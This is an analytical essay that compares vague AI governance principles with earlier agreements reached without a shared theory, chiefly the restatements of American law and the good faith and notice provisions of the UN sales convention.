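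The 1949 book contained 30 of the replies. Goodale found 22 more in the archives, along with letters from people who refused to take part. One refusal came from Morris Ernst, a co-founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, who thought the era of general resolutions about liberty was over. The art historian Herbert Read did reply, but the UNESCO Courier quotes him as saying the very words "cannot be interchanged internationally without ambiguity and misunderstanding". Sceptics say much the same about AI principles today.

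The survey is therefore poor evidence that the world agreed about human rights. The Declaration may still be a good example of agreement without a shared theory, because the governments that voted for it had very different philosophies. But Maritain's condition for agreement was only that nobody ask why. For many AI principles, the parties would also need nobody to ask what the words require. The Declaration forbids slavery, and people who accept this for religious or secular reasons will all condemn a man who buys a labourer. Two governments that accept "appropriate human oversight" may not agree on whether any particular bank meets that requirement. AI principles are more like the Declaration's vaguer articles than its ban on slavery.

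### Two camps in AI policy

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed using Sunstein's idea in AI policy. They worried about a split between people who study present problems, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and people who study long-term risks from much more advanced AI. They feared that policymakers would treat a divided community as a set of interest groups.

Stix and Maas support this with historical examples. Nanotechnology researchers argued in public in the early 2000s and, in their view, missed a chance to influence how governments handled the technology. By contrast, the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on a few concrete policy goals and kept to them, which helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty on such systems. A few chosen examples can't prove much, and the two groups differed in many other ways.

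Stix and Maas recommend an incompletely theorised agreement when a disagreement looks intractable and the parties urgently need to deal with a practical problem. Both camps could, for example, support norms that make researchers consider misuse before they publish. One camp might want this because criminals could exploit a language model now, and the other because open publication could become dangerous as AI gets more capable. Stix and Maas also suggest such agreements on military AI, disinformation, and systems that manipulate what people see and believe.

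They admit that such agreements have drawbacks. One is that an agreement can break down easily because nobody has worked out how far it extends. Suppose both camps back a rule that a laboratory must check a model for misuse before releasing it, and an unusually capable model passes. One camp may want the model released so that outsiders can test it for bias, while the other wants it kept secret.

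Stix and Maas also call these agreements a stopgap. If the two camps quickly settle on one policy, they may cut short a conversation that would have led both to prefer a different one. The proposal also assumes that AI problems are urgent and that the camps can't resolve their dispute soon. Stix and Maas acknowledge that others might contest both assumptions.

Stix and Maas's last warning applies directly to AI principles. If the parties agree only that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", they have no policy to carry out, and appearing to agree makes it harder for them to argue openly about what they meant. Stix and Maas call this a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario". They would prefer agreement on something like a certification scheme that names the safety tests a product must pass. Stix made this criticism from inside the policy process, while coordinating the European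 Commission's expert group on AI.

They therefore argue for agreeing on particular policies, and they treat vague principles as one way the attempt can fail. A defender of the lists needs to argue instead that people can make a vague text definite later.

### Who decides what the words mean

There is some evidence that vague principles can become binding rules, since the OECD's principle that people should know when they are dealing with AI later became a legal duty in the EU. Vague wording can also keep governments in a negotiation they would otherwise leave. If the OECD's members had insisted on settling exactly what a bank must tell a rejected applicant, they might still have had no text to revise in 2024. Vague wording is also useful to the public, because a customer of a company that has promised "appropriate human oversight" can at least demand to know what oversight there was.

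But somebody still has to make the decision the drafters avoided. Sunstein notes that legislators could often create regulatory agencies only by telling them to make "feasible" or "reasonable" rules, which leaves the details to "people who were not parties to the agreement". Suppose some legislators call a safety device feasible if engineers can build it, and others only if factories can afford it. Both groups can vote for the law, but the agency will have to pick one reading, and one group will have voted for a law that is then applied in a way it opposes.

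The people who fill in the details of AI principles often work for the company the principles are meant to govern. An agency usually has to answer to a legislature and the courts, but a bank that interprets its own promise of oversight can choose the least demanding reading. It can also leave out part of a principle unintentionally, much as the coding instructions that Gao and colleagues studied left out discrimination.

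Vague wording can also let drafters postpone a dispute that people need to have, and the delay can harm others. Each month that a bank uses one measure of fairness, for example, it rejects some applicants whom it would have accepted under another.

Delay also tends to favour existing practice. Sunstein concedes that by relying on past sentences, the sentencing commissioners may have preserved judgments based on "ignorance, confusion, or prejudice". Similarly, "appropriate" oversight could come to mean whatever most companies were doing by the time anyone asked what it meant. Agreement on that meaning would be substantive, but it wouldn't show that the meaning was good.

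### Conditions for useful vagueness

Whether vague wording does more good than harm probably depends on what happens after people adopt it. At a minimum, someone other than the party it restrains needs the authority to say what it means. Mittelstadt makes a similar point by comparing AI with medicine, where doctors answer to professional boards and courts. Neither the OECD nor UNESCO has a court that could tell a bank whether its oversight was good enough.

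The interpreter also needs repeated cases and has to publish reasons for deciding them. Other banks can learn very little from one ruling about one loan. After fifty rulings, a bank's lawyers could probably predict the next one, even if the judges had never agreed on a theory of fairness. In this way, agreement on an abstraction can gradually become agreement on cases, the kind of agreement that most of Sunstein's arguments support. AI may make this harder than usual, because a person who doesn't know that software rejected her loan application is unlikely to challenge the software. Many of the disputes that could give a principle its meaning may therefore never reach anyone with the power to rule on them.

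Finally, the parties need a way to revise the text when technology changes or when an interpreter reaches a result they can't accept. Otherwise a government that dislikes a ruling can only put up with it, ignore it or withdraw. The OECD revised its principles in 2024, though those changes show that revision can loosen a text.

AI principles are too new to test these conditions properly, but courts have worked with vague legal terms for longer. The UN's 1980 sales convention, for example, refers to "good faith" without defining it, and no single court has final authority over its meaning. If these conditions are correct, vague terms should become more definite where one court can settle many similar cases, and stay unsettled where courts in different countries reach their own conclusions and governments rarely amend the text.

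## Restatements of American law and the disputes behind them

Judges made most of the American law on contracts and accidents, and each state's highest court has final authority over its own state's version. Fifty courts can therefore answer the same question differently, and no higher court can choose between their answers. The American Law Institute (ALI), a private organization, tries to choose by writing restatements. It studies what the courts have decided, publishes a rule, and hopes judges will follow it.

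### Why lawyers founded the American Law Institute

After the Civil War, American lawyers complained about the quantity of law, much as people later complained about the number of AI principles. In 1874 the *Albany Law Journal* estimated that American case reports filled at least 2,000 volumes and grew by a hundred a year, as Crystal recounts in *Codification and the Rise of the Restatement Movement* (1979). States differed on the rules for forming a contract by post and the grounds for divorce. According to American Bar Association figures, appeal courts reversed about half the cases that reached them, so even a lawyer who knew the precedents must have had trouble predicting who would win.

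Corporate lawyers wanted to remove the contradictions between court decisions, and so did full-time law professors, who were then a new profession. The professors disliked contradictions for their own sake. Joseph Beale of Harvard wrote in 1914 that courts sometimes misunderstood the common law, but that "the general scientific law remains unchanged in spite of these errors". If Beale was right, printing one rule and dropping the competing ones loses only mistakes, but if courts disagree because they want different things, it also loses the aims behind the dropped rules.

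Leading members of the legal profession founded the American Law Institute (ALI) in 1923. The ALI has no power to make law. *Relying on Restatements* (Balganesh, 2022) reports that its founders nevertheless wanted restatements to carry more weight than any textbook and nearly as much as court decisions. They also wanted members from every part of the profession, so that judges would see the work as the profession's own. Judges did come to rely on the restatements. A 2022 search of American court opinions for the words "Restatement of" found more than 9,880 results.

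### How reporters write a restatement

The ALI's governing Council appoints one or more experts, called reporters, to draft the text. Advisers and interested members comment on the drafts, but the reporters can ignore their comments. The Council must approve each draft before it goes to the whole membership, which adopts it by majority vote. Adams (2007), in *Blaming the Mirror*, reports a remark by Judge Charles Clark that no reporter ever lost on an issue if he persisted long enough. Clark may have been exaggerating, but his remark suggests that the members' vote is weak evidence that they all hold the view in the text.

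The finished text has three parts. The rule is in bold type, which lawyers call black letter, and reads like a section of a statute. Comments explain the rule and the reasons for it, and the members vote on both. The reporter's notes list sources and discuss the case law. Nobody votes on the notes, and the ALI treats them as the reporter's own work.

Members don't always vote on the final wording, because their approval usually lets the reporters keep making changes. This mattered for a rule about people who profit from breaking a contract. An early draft applied only to "opportunistic" breaches. The final version dropped that condition and replaced "intentional" with "deliberate". In 2015 the US Supreme Court had to apply the rule in a dispute between Kansas and Nebraska over river water. The majority thought that a state that knowingly risked breaking the agreement had broken it deliberately,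 while Justice Thomas, dissenting, thought the rule still required opportunism. The ALI doesn't record most of its deliberations and keeps its drafts from the public, so nobody could check what the drafters had meant, and the justices had to work out for themselves what the word the members had agreed on required.

### What the form does to a split among courts

Suppose a landlord promises to mend a new tenant's cellar stairs but doesn't, and the tenant falls. For a long time most American courts held that the tenant could not sue for the injury, because a landlord who has handed over the premises no longer controls them. By the 1960s a growing minority of courts disagreed.

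A reporter has to state a rule even where courts differ. The ALI's style manual tells reporters to work out what most courts have decided, which way decisions are moving, which rule fits best with the rest of the law, and which rule is better. They don't have to follow the majority. On the landlord's promise to repair, section 357 of the second torts restatement (1965) favors the tenant, and it has the same form as rules that nearly every court accepted.

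An earlier rule, Section 339 of the first torts restatement (1934), gave readers even less warning. It required landowners to take more care to protect trespassing children from dangerous conditions. William Prosser, a leading scholar, called it "a new point of departure for the modern law". But Balganesh points out that nothing in the rule, comments or notes suggested that it was new.

Readers of section 357 were better off, because they could learn from a comment that the rule was the minority position. The founders had asked reporters to set out any differences between the restated law and each state's decisions, and the style manual still includes an instruction to report conflicts. But Samuel Williston, the reporter for the first contracts restatement, left out citations in the hope that the text would "achieve an authority of its own". Some early restaters at least marked unsettled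 points with a caveat, so a judge could see that the question was open.

When reporters do their job well, their notes preserve the disagreement that the black letter leaves out. A judge who dislikes the printed rule can look up the courts that rejected it and read their reasons. But the notes mostly record disagreement among courts. They needn't mention what the ALI's own members argued about, and the reporter who writes them may have just won the dispute he or she is describing. Balganesh found that judges routinely cite the notes as if they had the same standing as the comments, though members approved the comments and not the notes.

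### The realists' objections

In the 1920s and 1930s, scholars known as the legal realists argued that lawyers should treat law as a means to particular ends. They doubted that legal concepts had fixed meanings from which a judge could deduce the answer to a case. Some of them, including Karl Llewellyn, were cautiously hopeful about restatements at first. Crystal argues that their opposition grew as they worked out their own views, and that restatements helped them define their own position by contrast.

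An early dispute was over the word "domicile", roughly a person's legal home. Beale, who was now the reporter for the restatement on conflicts between states' laws, wanted one definition for that whole restatement and preferably for others too. At the ALI's 1925 meeting, Walter Wheeler Cook objected that the word's meaning varied with context. A court might reasonably treat a woman as domiciled in Ohio when it decides who inherits her house, but in New York when it decides whether she can divorce there. Beale's assistant, Austin Scott, replied that the reporters had analysed the cases and found a core meaning that held in every context.

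The same argument could arise over "fairness" in AI, but the AI reviewers lacked the kind of evidence Scott had. He could cite decisions in which courts had applied the word he and Cook disputed to actual people, and Cook could have answered with others.

Charles Clark, who later became a judge, reviewed the contracts restatement in 1933. He accused the American Law Institute of "seeking the force of a statute without statutory enactment". He also complained that black letter, the short statement of a rule, can never "state pages of history and policy and honest study and deliberation". He thought the restaters were caught between the law as it was and the law as it should be, and often ended up with "only the law that was".

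Clark's point about length matters because judges make law by giving reasons for their decisions, which later judges use to work out whether a decision covers new facts. If a court makes a landlord pay because he had promised to mend the stairs and the tenant relied on the promise, a later judge can ask whether anyone relied on the promise in the new case. A judge who has only the sentence "landlords who promise repairs are liable" can't tell whether reliance mattered. American courts have long warned against reading a judgment word by word like a statute, but restaters build their rules out of judgments, and courts then read those rules like statutes.

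The contracts restatement also shows how disagreement among restaters can lead to competing rules. It had a strict definition of consideration, which is what a person gives in return for a promise and what normally makes the promise enforceable. Arthur Corbin, a realist who worked on the project, pointed to many decisions that had enforced promises more freely. The historian Grant Gilmore, whose views Crystal summarises, thought this was why the restatement also included section 90, which lets a court enforce a promise without consideration if that is the only way to avoid injustice. Judges then had to decide when each rule applied. Lists of AI principles that include both privacy and fairness similarly leave readers to decide when one should give way to the other.

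Leon Green criticised the torts restatement in 1935 for ignoring courts' need for doctrine they could use as a tool of justice. But in 1948 he called section 339, the rule on trespassing children, "a great factor in influencing many courts to change or clarify their doctrines". In 1935 he seems to have underestimated what judges could do with a black-letter rule, at least when the reporter had written a reform into it.

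### The opposite complaint, and a defence

Conservative critics object to that kind of reform. In the water case, Justice Scalia wrote that restatement drafters had stopped describing the law and now set out "their aspirations for what the law ought to be". He therefore thought it unsafe to assume that a modern restatement describes existing law.

Balganesh, an ALI member, thinks Scalia was right to warn judges but wrong about the history. The founders said openly that restatements should improve the law, though only where the aims were already widely accepted. They told restaters to avoid changes that would be a matter of "general public concern and discussion". The first torts restatement contained reforms, including Section 339.

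Critics call restatements both too timid and too bold. Each side can find examples because the black letter looks the same whether the reporter was describing the law or revising it. AI principles have the same ambiguity. "AI systems should be transparent" might describe what most issuers already require or what the drafter would like them to require.

Adams argues that critics often blame restatements for the courts' faults. If the cases are muddled or old-fashioned, an accurate summary will be too. This answers the charge of timidity, but not Clark's complaint about lost reasons, because the cases contained the reasons and the restaters removed them.

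A more practical defence is that a restatement gives everyone a shared text to argue about, and that any court can reject it. Courts and legislatures have often rejected restatements. Nebraska's supreme court chose the minority rule on hospital negligence in 1970, although the restatement followed the majority rule. North Dakota's supreme court said in 1986 that it would keep citing restatements but could not "adopt" any part of them, since it wasn't a legislature. After the ALI approved a restatement on liability insurance in 2018, Arkansas, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee passed laws to stop their courts from relying on it.

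Still, courts can find it easier to follow a printed rule than to examine it. A study of Pennsylvania from 1939 to 1949 found that three out of four cases raising a new question relied on the torts restatement. In those years the state's supreme court followed the restatement every time it cited a section, except once. The ALI's director reported these results with some pride, and Pennsylvania may have been unusually keen on the restatement. But the results suggest that the freedom to reject a restatement protects people only where judges are willing to use it.

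### Section 402A and product liability

In the early 1960s, someone hurt by a defective product usually had to prove the maker had been careless, or sue under a contract they often didn't have. Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts made sellers strictly liable for defective products that were unreasonably dangerous. An injured user could win even if the seller had taken every care and had never dealt with them.

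The law was still unsettled when the ALI published the section in 1965. A few landmark decisions had already taken the same position, and some of them had prompted the drafting. But one writer noted that year that people were calling the section "the most radical and spectacular development in tort law in this century", a description that would not fit a rule most courts already followed. Connecticut's supreme court considered the question the same year and found no precedent in its own state that dealt directly with the point.

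The supreme courts of Pennsylvania and Mississippi adopted the wording of section 402A as state law in 1966, and Wisconsin's did so in 1967. North Dakota and Kansas followed in the 1970s. One scholar likened the spread to a prairie fire, and Balganesh thinks 402A is probably the most cited provision in any restatement. The rule had thin support at the start, although its bold type implied a consensus. Within about a decade, something like that consensus existed.

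It is harder to say how much of this the restatement caused. The landmark decisions might have spread without it, and Illinois is some evidence that they would have. In *Suvada v. White Motor Co.* (1965), the state's supreme court reviewed the history, the scholarship and the earlier cases, and decided that public policy justified strict liability. It mentioned only afterwards that its views "coincide with the position taken in section 402A". The restatement clearly had more influence in Pennsylvania, where the court adopted its exact language. It probably made the change faster and more uniform, even if many states would have made the same change anyway.

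Balganesh uses Illinois and Pennsylvania to show that how a court relies on a restatement affects what later judges can do. The Illinois court had given its own reasons, so later judges there felt free to adjust the rule, sometimes without mentioning the restatement. Courts that adopt black letter as law tend to argue about its words instead. Pennsylvania adopted the rule on landlords' promises in 1968 because of a housing shortage and tenants' weak position. The text helped change the law at the time but made later change harder, and more than fifty years later the state's courts were still applying it, although the landlord and tenant law around it had changed a great deal.

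Courts also rely on restaters to tell them what most other courts think. In 1997, New York's highest court had to decide whether clients could see their former lawyers' files, and it reviewed the competing decisions itself before agreeing with the restatement. The Virgin Islands' supreme court was less careful with the ALI's 1998 restatement on product liability, which narrowed 402A by requiring the victim of a bad design to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. The court followed the restatement mainly because the restaters said the rule reflected "the strong majority of cases", and it didn't check that claim. Pennsylvania's supreme court examined how the restaters had sorted the cases, found serious problems with their method, and in 2014 declined to adopt the new rule.

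Announcing a consensus doesn't always create one, but the American Law Institute's citation records help create one. The institute has published court citations to its restatements since 1934, without distinguishing courts that adopted a rule from those that cited it in passing. A judge who sees a long list of citations may assume the rule is well established and cite it too, which makes the list longer.

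### Counting decisions on consumer contracts

In 2012 the American Law Institute appointed three law professors as reporters for a restatement of consumer contracts, the kind people accept by clicking "I agree". Courts seemed to disagree about many of the basic questions. Reporters had always used their own judgment to pick out the leading cases, but these three also collected every decision they could find on each disputed question, coded its facts, outcome and reasoning, and measured how often courts in other states had cited it (Bar-Gill, Ben-Shahar and Marotta-Wurgler, *A Companion Guide to the Restatement of Consumer Contracts*, 2025). The draft relied on six such studies, a step that Credit Slips' *Restatement of Consumer Contracts* (2019) described as major and novel for a restatement.

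The reporters coded court decisions much as reviewers coded AI documents. Their best-known study asked whether the privacy policy on a company's website is part of its contract with the customer. If it is, a customer may be able to sue a company that breaks its promises about data, and a company may be able to argue that the customer agreed to its practices. Textbooks relied on an early decision involving Northwest Airlines, in which the judge ruled that the policy was not part of the contract. The reporters found that most courts had since ruled the other way.

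Gregory Klass, a contracts scholar at Georgetown University, went through the same decisions and got different numbers. In *The Restatement of Consumer Contracts and Quantitative Caselaw Studies* (Klass, 2017), he reported considerably less support for the draft than the reporters had found. Public Citizen's *Klass Paper Critiques Restatement of Consumer Contracts Treatment of Privacy Policies* reprints the figures from an early version of his study:

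| | Reporters | Klass |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in the dataset | 51 | The same 51 |
| Decisions that answer the question | 40 | 15 |
| Ratio of "contract" to "not a contract" | 7 to 1 | Slightly under 3 to 1 |
| Trend towards "contract" | Clear and growing | Not strong |
| Which decisions had more influence | Those saying "contract" | Neither |

The gap comes mostly from how each side decided which cases count. Suppose a judge dismisses a customer's claim because she lost no money, and also remarks that the privacy policy was a contract. Because the remark didn't affect the result, it is a dictum rather than a holding, and later courts don't have to follow it. The reporters included dicta because they wanted to capture how courts reason and which reasoning catches on. Klass counted only holdings. He also objected to counting cases in which the company had used its policy as a defence, because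 he thought they depended on the rules about consent in accident law, which are separate from contract law.

The small sample makes this worse. With 15 decisions, a ratio slightly under 3 to 1 must be 11 to 4. If a coder changed one decision from "not a contract" to "contract", the ratio would rise to 4 to 1, and one change the other way would lower it to 2 to 1. All 15 decisions came from trial courts, and most concerned a motion to dismiss, where the judge asks only whether the claim could succeed if what the customer alleges is true.

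In the published version of his paper, *Empiricism and Privacy Policies in the Restatement of Consumer Contract Law* (2019), Klass again could not reproduce the reporters' results. He concluded that many judgment calls were hidden in their numbers, and that the ALI's closed process might not suit this kind of research.

His work prompted others to check two more of the six studies. Levitin and colleagues (2019), in *The Faulty Foundation of the Draft Restatement of Consumer Contracts*, recoded 186 cases without looking at the reporters' codes. They found that nearly two-thirds of the cases in the dataset on companies changing a contract's terms on their own were irrelevant. Some were disputes between businesses, one was a duplicate, and higher courts had overturned others. Nearly half the cases in the other dataset, on contracts that people accept with a click, were also irrelevant. Among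 the relevant ones, courts refused to enforce the contract more often than the reporters had found.

Bar-Gill and colleagues answer that none of this changed the direction of the rules. They put one critic's ratio for privacy policies at 4 to 1, higher than in Klass's early version, and argue that a restatement should state the same rule whether the ratio is 7 to 1 or 4 to 1. That is a fair point, since 11 to 4 is still a majority, but it doesn't support the claims about trend and influence. Fifteen early rulings by trial judges are also a weak basis for saying what American law is. The reporters deserve credit for sharing their data, because nobody could have found the problems without it.

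The argument about numbers was partly about the rule itself. Bar-Gill and colleagues suspect that dislike of the results drove some of the recoding. Consumer advocates thought the draft made it too easy for companies to bind people to terms they hadn't read, and a group of state attorneys general protested before the vote planned for May 2019. On the business side, the American Bankers Association complained to the ALI's Council that most of the proposed rules departed from the common law, and that revisions only added ways for customers to challenge contracts. The ALI shelved the draft for further consideration, according to *A Critique of Consumer Advocacy Against the Restatement of the Law*, a student article that supports the reporters' reading of the cases.

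The members approved a revised text in May 2022, and the ALI published it in 2024. McCoy (2025), in *Inflection Points In The Drafting Of The Restatement On Consumer Contracts*, recounts that the idea of salience, roughly whether consumers notice a term when they buy, disappeared from the black letter (the rules printed in bold) after opposition inside the ALI. In her view, the final version generally lets fine print bind people who had proper notice of it, subject to defences that are hard to prove. The case counts remain only in the reporters' notes, which are not part of the ALI's official text, so a judge who reads only the black letter won't learn about them or about the recounts that disagreed.

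Klass lost the argument over the draft, but in *How to Use the New Restatement of Consumer Contracts* (Ayres and Klass, 2024), he and Ian Ayres call the restatement a valuable resource, pick out six parts that deserve judges' attention, and suggest ways for courts to go beyond it. Defenders of a shared text hope it will work this way, with critics still able to use it and push for something better.

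### What carries over to AI principles

The consumer contracts dispute should lower confidence in counts of AI principles. The expert reporters asked a fairly definite question, whether a privacy policy is a contract, and they and Klass still disagreed about how many of the same 51 decisions had answered it. Reviewers of AI documents ask whether a text is "about" fairness or responsibility, which requires far more judgment from a coder, so another team could easily get different totals from the same documents.

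Section 402A suggests that published lists of AI principles can also help create the agreement they report. A government that wants to look responsible may copy a principle because a review describes it as widely accepted, and the next review will count that government as further support.

The main difference is that restaters could base their rules on court decisions, while reviewers of AI principles had only the wording of the principles. Someone who doubts the rule on privacy policies can look up the Northwest Airlines decision and read what the airline had promised, what it did with its passengers' data, and why the judge ruled for the airline. Two courts that reach the same verdict on the same facts have shown some agreement in substance.

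Decided cases also make a restated rule definite enough to reject. Nebraska's judges could reject the rule on hospital negligence because they knew which patients would win or lose under it. A principle such as "appropriate human oversight" is difficult to reject because nobody knows who would lose. The ALI's founders told restaters to stay out of public controversies, whereas AI principles cover surveillance, weapons and job losses, on which governments and voters are openly divided.

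A reviewer who wanted to attach cases to the AI principles could collect regulators' rulings, court judgments, and companies' records of systems they changed or refused to release. Few of these were available when most of the lists of principles came out, and companies have little reason to publish their records.

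## The United Nations sales convention and other harmonised law

Suppose an Italian company sells a packing machine to a company in Ohio, and the machine breaks down. If their contract doesn't name a law, a court may first have to decide whether Italian or American law governs the sale. The United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods avoids this by giving both companies the same rules. Governments negotiated the convention's wording, as they did for the OECD's and UNESCO's AI principles, whereas American restatements summarise what one country's courts have decided. Unlike those principles, the convention is binding law, so courts have had to decide what its vaguest words mean.

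The project began in 1928, when the jurist Ernst Rabel proposed a uniform sales law, as Sim recounts in *The Scope and Application of Good Faith in the Vienna Convention* (2001). The project led to two treaties in 1964, but only nine states put them into effect, partly because other states saw them as products of continental western Europe. The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, took over in 1968 and reserved seats for every region.

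In 1980, delegates from 62 states met in Vienna for five weeks and unanimously approved the convention. *The Political Economy of International Sales Law* (Gillette and Scott, 2005) cites a rough count of 22 developed western countries, 11 socialist countries and 29 from what people then called the Third World. The convention took effect in 1988. By October 2014 it had 83 member countries, including every major trading nation except the United Kingdom, South Africa and India, according to *The Modest Role of Good Faith in Uniform Sales Law* (Walt, 2015).

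The convention covers how companies make a contract, what the buyer and seller owe each other, and what happens if one of them breaks the contract. It doesn't cover whether a contract is valid, who owns the goods, or injuries that the goods cause.

### Three ways to leave a dispute unresolved

Delegates who couldn't agree sometimes chose a vague term. Under Article 7(1), anyone interpreting the convention should consider its international character, the need for countries to apply it in the same way, and the need to encourage "good faith in international trade". No article defines good faith. It could mean only that a company mustn't lie, or it could mean that it must help the other side carry out the contract, even at its own expense.

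Under Article 78, on late payment, a party that hasn't received the price, or another sum that is due, "is entitled to interest on it", but no article sets a rate. One of the 1964 treaties had set the rate for late payment of the price at 1% above the official discount rate in the seller's country. The delegates in Vienna couldn't agree on a formula, and some came from countries where religious law forbids interest. If a buyer pays €1 million two years late, simple interest comes to €60,000 at 3% and €180,000 at 9%, and both are compatible with Article 78.

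The delegates set a flexible time limit for complaints about defective goods. Under Article 39(1), a buyer "loses the right to rely on a lack of conformity of the goods" unless the buyer tells the seller what is wrong "within a reasonable time" after the buyer discovered the defect or ought to have discovered it. Article 39(2) adds a final deadline of two years after the buyer receives the goods, which Schroeter (2015) identifies as the only fixed time limit in the convention. A buyer who complains too late usually loses every remedy, even if the defect is undisputed. A flexible standard makes sense for goods as different as lemons and turbines, but it also allowed countries with strict rules and countries with lenient ones to agree to the same wording.

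Governments can also opt out of parts of the convention openly, and *Critical Reflections on the United Nations Convention on Contracts* (Rosett, 1984) lists several ways. A country that requires written contracts can keep that rule. Any country can exclude the whole part on forming contracts or the whole part on performance and remedies when it joins. Under Article 28, a court need not order a seller to hand over the goods if it wouldn't do so under its own country's law.

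*Facing the Truth* (Bailey, 1999) argues that national reservations undermine the uniformity the convention was meant to create. Reservations do make the law differ between countries, but a lawyer can look up whether a country has insisted on written contracts. There is no equivalent record of what each country meant by good faith when it ratified Article 7(1).

### How good faith got into the convention

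The dispute over good faith is older than the convention. According to Mazzacano (2025), in *From an Interpretive Tool to Substantive Law*, Belgium proposed good faith as a general principle at the 1964 conference, and France objected that national courts would interpret it in different and even arbitrary ways.

Hungary revived the idea in UNCITRAL's working group in 1977. Its proposal required companies negotiating a contract to "observe the principles of fair dealing and act in good faith". The proposal originally also denied legal protection to conduct that broke this rule, and would have made a careless negotiator pay the other side's costs. Most of the group liked the general idea, but the group removed both consequences and kept only the duty. National courts would therefore have had to decide what happened to a company that broke it.

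When the full commission met in 1978, Sim reports, opponents of the clause argued that an international concept of good faith was too vague to use, and that judges would therefore fall back on their own country's version. Supporters replied that courts would work out its content case by case. Some developing countries backed good faith but objected to "fair dealing", because they feared that judges would treat existing business practices as fair, even those that disadvantaged poorer countries.

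A small group then looked for a compromise. The group rejected moving the reference to good faith to the preamble, where it would have had no effect, and put it in the article on interpreting the convention. Italy tried in Vienna to restore a duty of good faith covering the making, interpretation and performance of contracts. The delegates overwhelmingly rejected this, mostly because they didn't want to reopen a hard-won compromise.

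The convention kept the phrase "good faith", as its supporters wanted, but opponents made sure it stayed out of the rules on what companies must do. Mazzacano thinks this was less a compromise than a recognition that the delegates disagreed. That seems right, since the two sides accepted the same wording without settling whether a company could ever violate good faith.

### What courts and arbitrators did with good faith

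Read literally, Article 7(1) instructs judges and arbitrators on how to interpret the convention and imposes no duty on companies. Most of the tribunals that Mazzacano reviews treated good faith as a duty anyway. In 1995 a Hungarian tribunal called it a standard of behaviour for the parties and ruled against a buyer that had supplied an expired bank guarantee. The following year a German court refused to let a car seller rely on a clause limiting its liability, because the seller knew the odometer had been turned back.

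Two arbitration tribunals of the International Chamber of Commerce took the opposite view. In 1997, one considered whether a German manufacturer had to keep supplying spare parts to its former exclusive distributor in Spain. The arbitrator found no such duty in Article 7(1) but found a basis for one in the German Civil Code. The other, in 2014, also held that Article 7(1) concerns only the interpretation of the convention.

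Walt agrees with these two tribunals about the text, but thinks it is probably too late to persuade other courts. Courts have moved towards a shared view of whom good faith binds, though the delegates repeatedly declined to adopt that view. Courts have moved much less towards agreement on what good faith requires.

Walt sorts the rulings by how much work good faith does in them:

- **A passing remark.** Spain's supreme court wrote in 2008 that good faith "should be highlighted", then ruled against a buyer of cars because the buyer had known about the defects and complained too late.
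- **An alternative reason.** A German court ruled in 2005 that a buyer wasn't bound by standard terms it had never received. It based this on the convention's rules for interpreting offers, and added that good faith led to the same result.
- **Extra support.** A Spanish court refused to enforce a clause on the back of a contract about where the parties could sue, and added that enforcing it would be contrary to good faith.
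- **The deciding reason.** In a few cases, the court would have needed another argument to reach its result without good faith.

Only the last group shows what good faith adds, and Walt finds most of those rulings doubtful. In one, an American buyer had agreed to sell a French company's jeans only in South America or Africa, but sold them in Spain. A French court cited good faith and awarded the seller 10,000 francs. Walt objects that the award exceeded the seller's loss, the most that Article 74 allows. Mazzacano describes it as a penalty for an abusive lawsuit and objects that the convention doesn't govern court procedure.

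In 2012 Germany's supreme court divided a loss equally between a seller that had knowingly delivered defective clay and a buyer that had used it without checking. The court based the split on a principle of good faith that it found in two other articles of the convention. One of them, Article 77, reduces the damages of a buyer who could have limited the loss. Walt points out that Article 77 applies equally to a buyer who made an honest mistake, so it doesn't depend on good faith. In his view, many of the convention's rules are instead meant to save companies the cost of negotiating protection for themselves.

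A 2018 study that Mazzacano cites found that German courts had issued 62% of the decisions that directly used Article 7(1). German judges already knew good faith from their own law, and in 2004 a German appeal court wrote that they could use well-established national principles to give the convention's version some content. Much of whatever meaning good faith has acquired under the convention comes from one country, as opponents of the clause had feared in 1978.

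### How long is a reasonable time?

Article 39 is easier to test because each ruling involves a number. These examples come from CISG-online's *"Reasonable time" by period*, a page in a public database of rulings on the convention, and from Andersen (2012), in *Article 39 of the CISG and Its "Noble Month" for Notice-Giving*:

| Country and year | Goods | When the buyer complained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
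| France, 1998 | Sports clothes | Six months | In time |
| United States, 2001 | Production line | Nearly six months after delivery | In time |
| Italy, 2009 | Industrial machine | Four months after delivery | In time |
| Germany, 1999 | Part for a tissue-making machine | Seven weeks after a breakdown | In time |
| Switzerland, 2015 | PVC windows and doors | A year after finding the defects | Too late |
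| Netherlands, 2018 | Not specified | Nearly four months after delivery | Too late |
| Belgium, 2011 | Frozen chicken | Over a month after delivery | Too late |
| Germany, 2005 | Used shoes | About three weeks after delivery | Too late |
| Germany, 1989 | Shoes | 16 days | Too late |
| Netherlands, 2009 | Lemons and tangerines | 12 days after delivery | Too late |

Differences between the goods explain part of the range. Fruit rots, while the American buyer's staff could not even operate the production line without the seller's engineers. But perishability does not explain why a French court accepted six months for sports clothes and a German court rejected 16 days for shoes, since clothes and shoes keep about equally well.

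Courts also disagree about what the deadline is for. Schwenzer (2005), in *The Noble Month (Arts. 38, 39 CISG)*, notes that American courts generally see it as a way to prevent fraud by buyers who delay, and have usually accepted more than a month. Germany's commercial code, by contrast, requires buyers to complain immediately in domestic sales.

In 1995 Schwenzer compared French, American and German practice and proposed about a month as a rough average. Courts could adjust it for perishable goods, for example. Lawyers called this the "noble month". Germany's supreme court used it that year in a case about mussels containing cadmium, although the judges considered a month very generous. Switzerland's supreme court later accepted a week for inspecting the goods and four weeks for complaining.

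The noble month didn't always make results predictable. In the tissue machine case, the part failed on 26 April 1993 and the buyer complained on 14 June. One calculation, recorded in the judgment of the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's supreme court, allowed two weeks for an expert report and then a month to complain, which made the complaint too late. The supreme court allowed three weeks for the inspection and four for the complaint, which made it just in time. Both calculations allowed roughly a month for the complaint, so the result depended on how long the inspection should have taken. Girsberger (2005) found that several courts, particularly in Austria and Germany, had trouble separating the inspection period from the complaint period.

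In 2004 the same supreme court upheld a ruling that used a two-week standard, without mentioning the noble month. Austrian courts also favour two weeks. Andersen looked at 23 German rulings from 2005 onwards. Four clearly supported the noble month, one conflicted with it, and the other 18 were consistent with several standards or were decided on other grounds. In 2019 a German appeal court again used two weeks as a rule of thumb for goods that don't spoil or change sharply in price.

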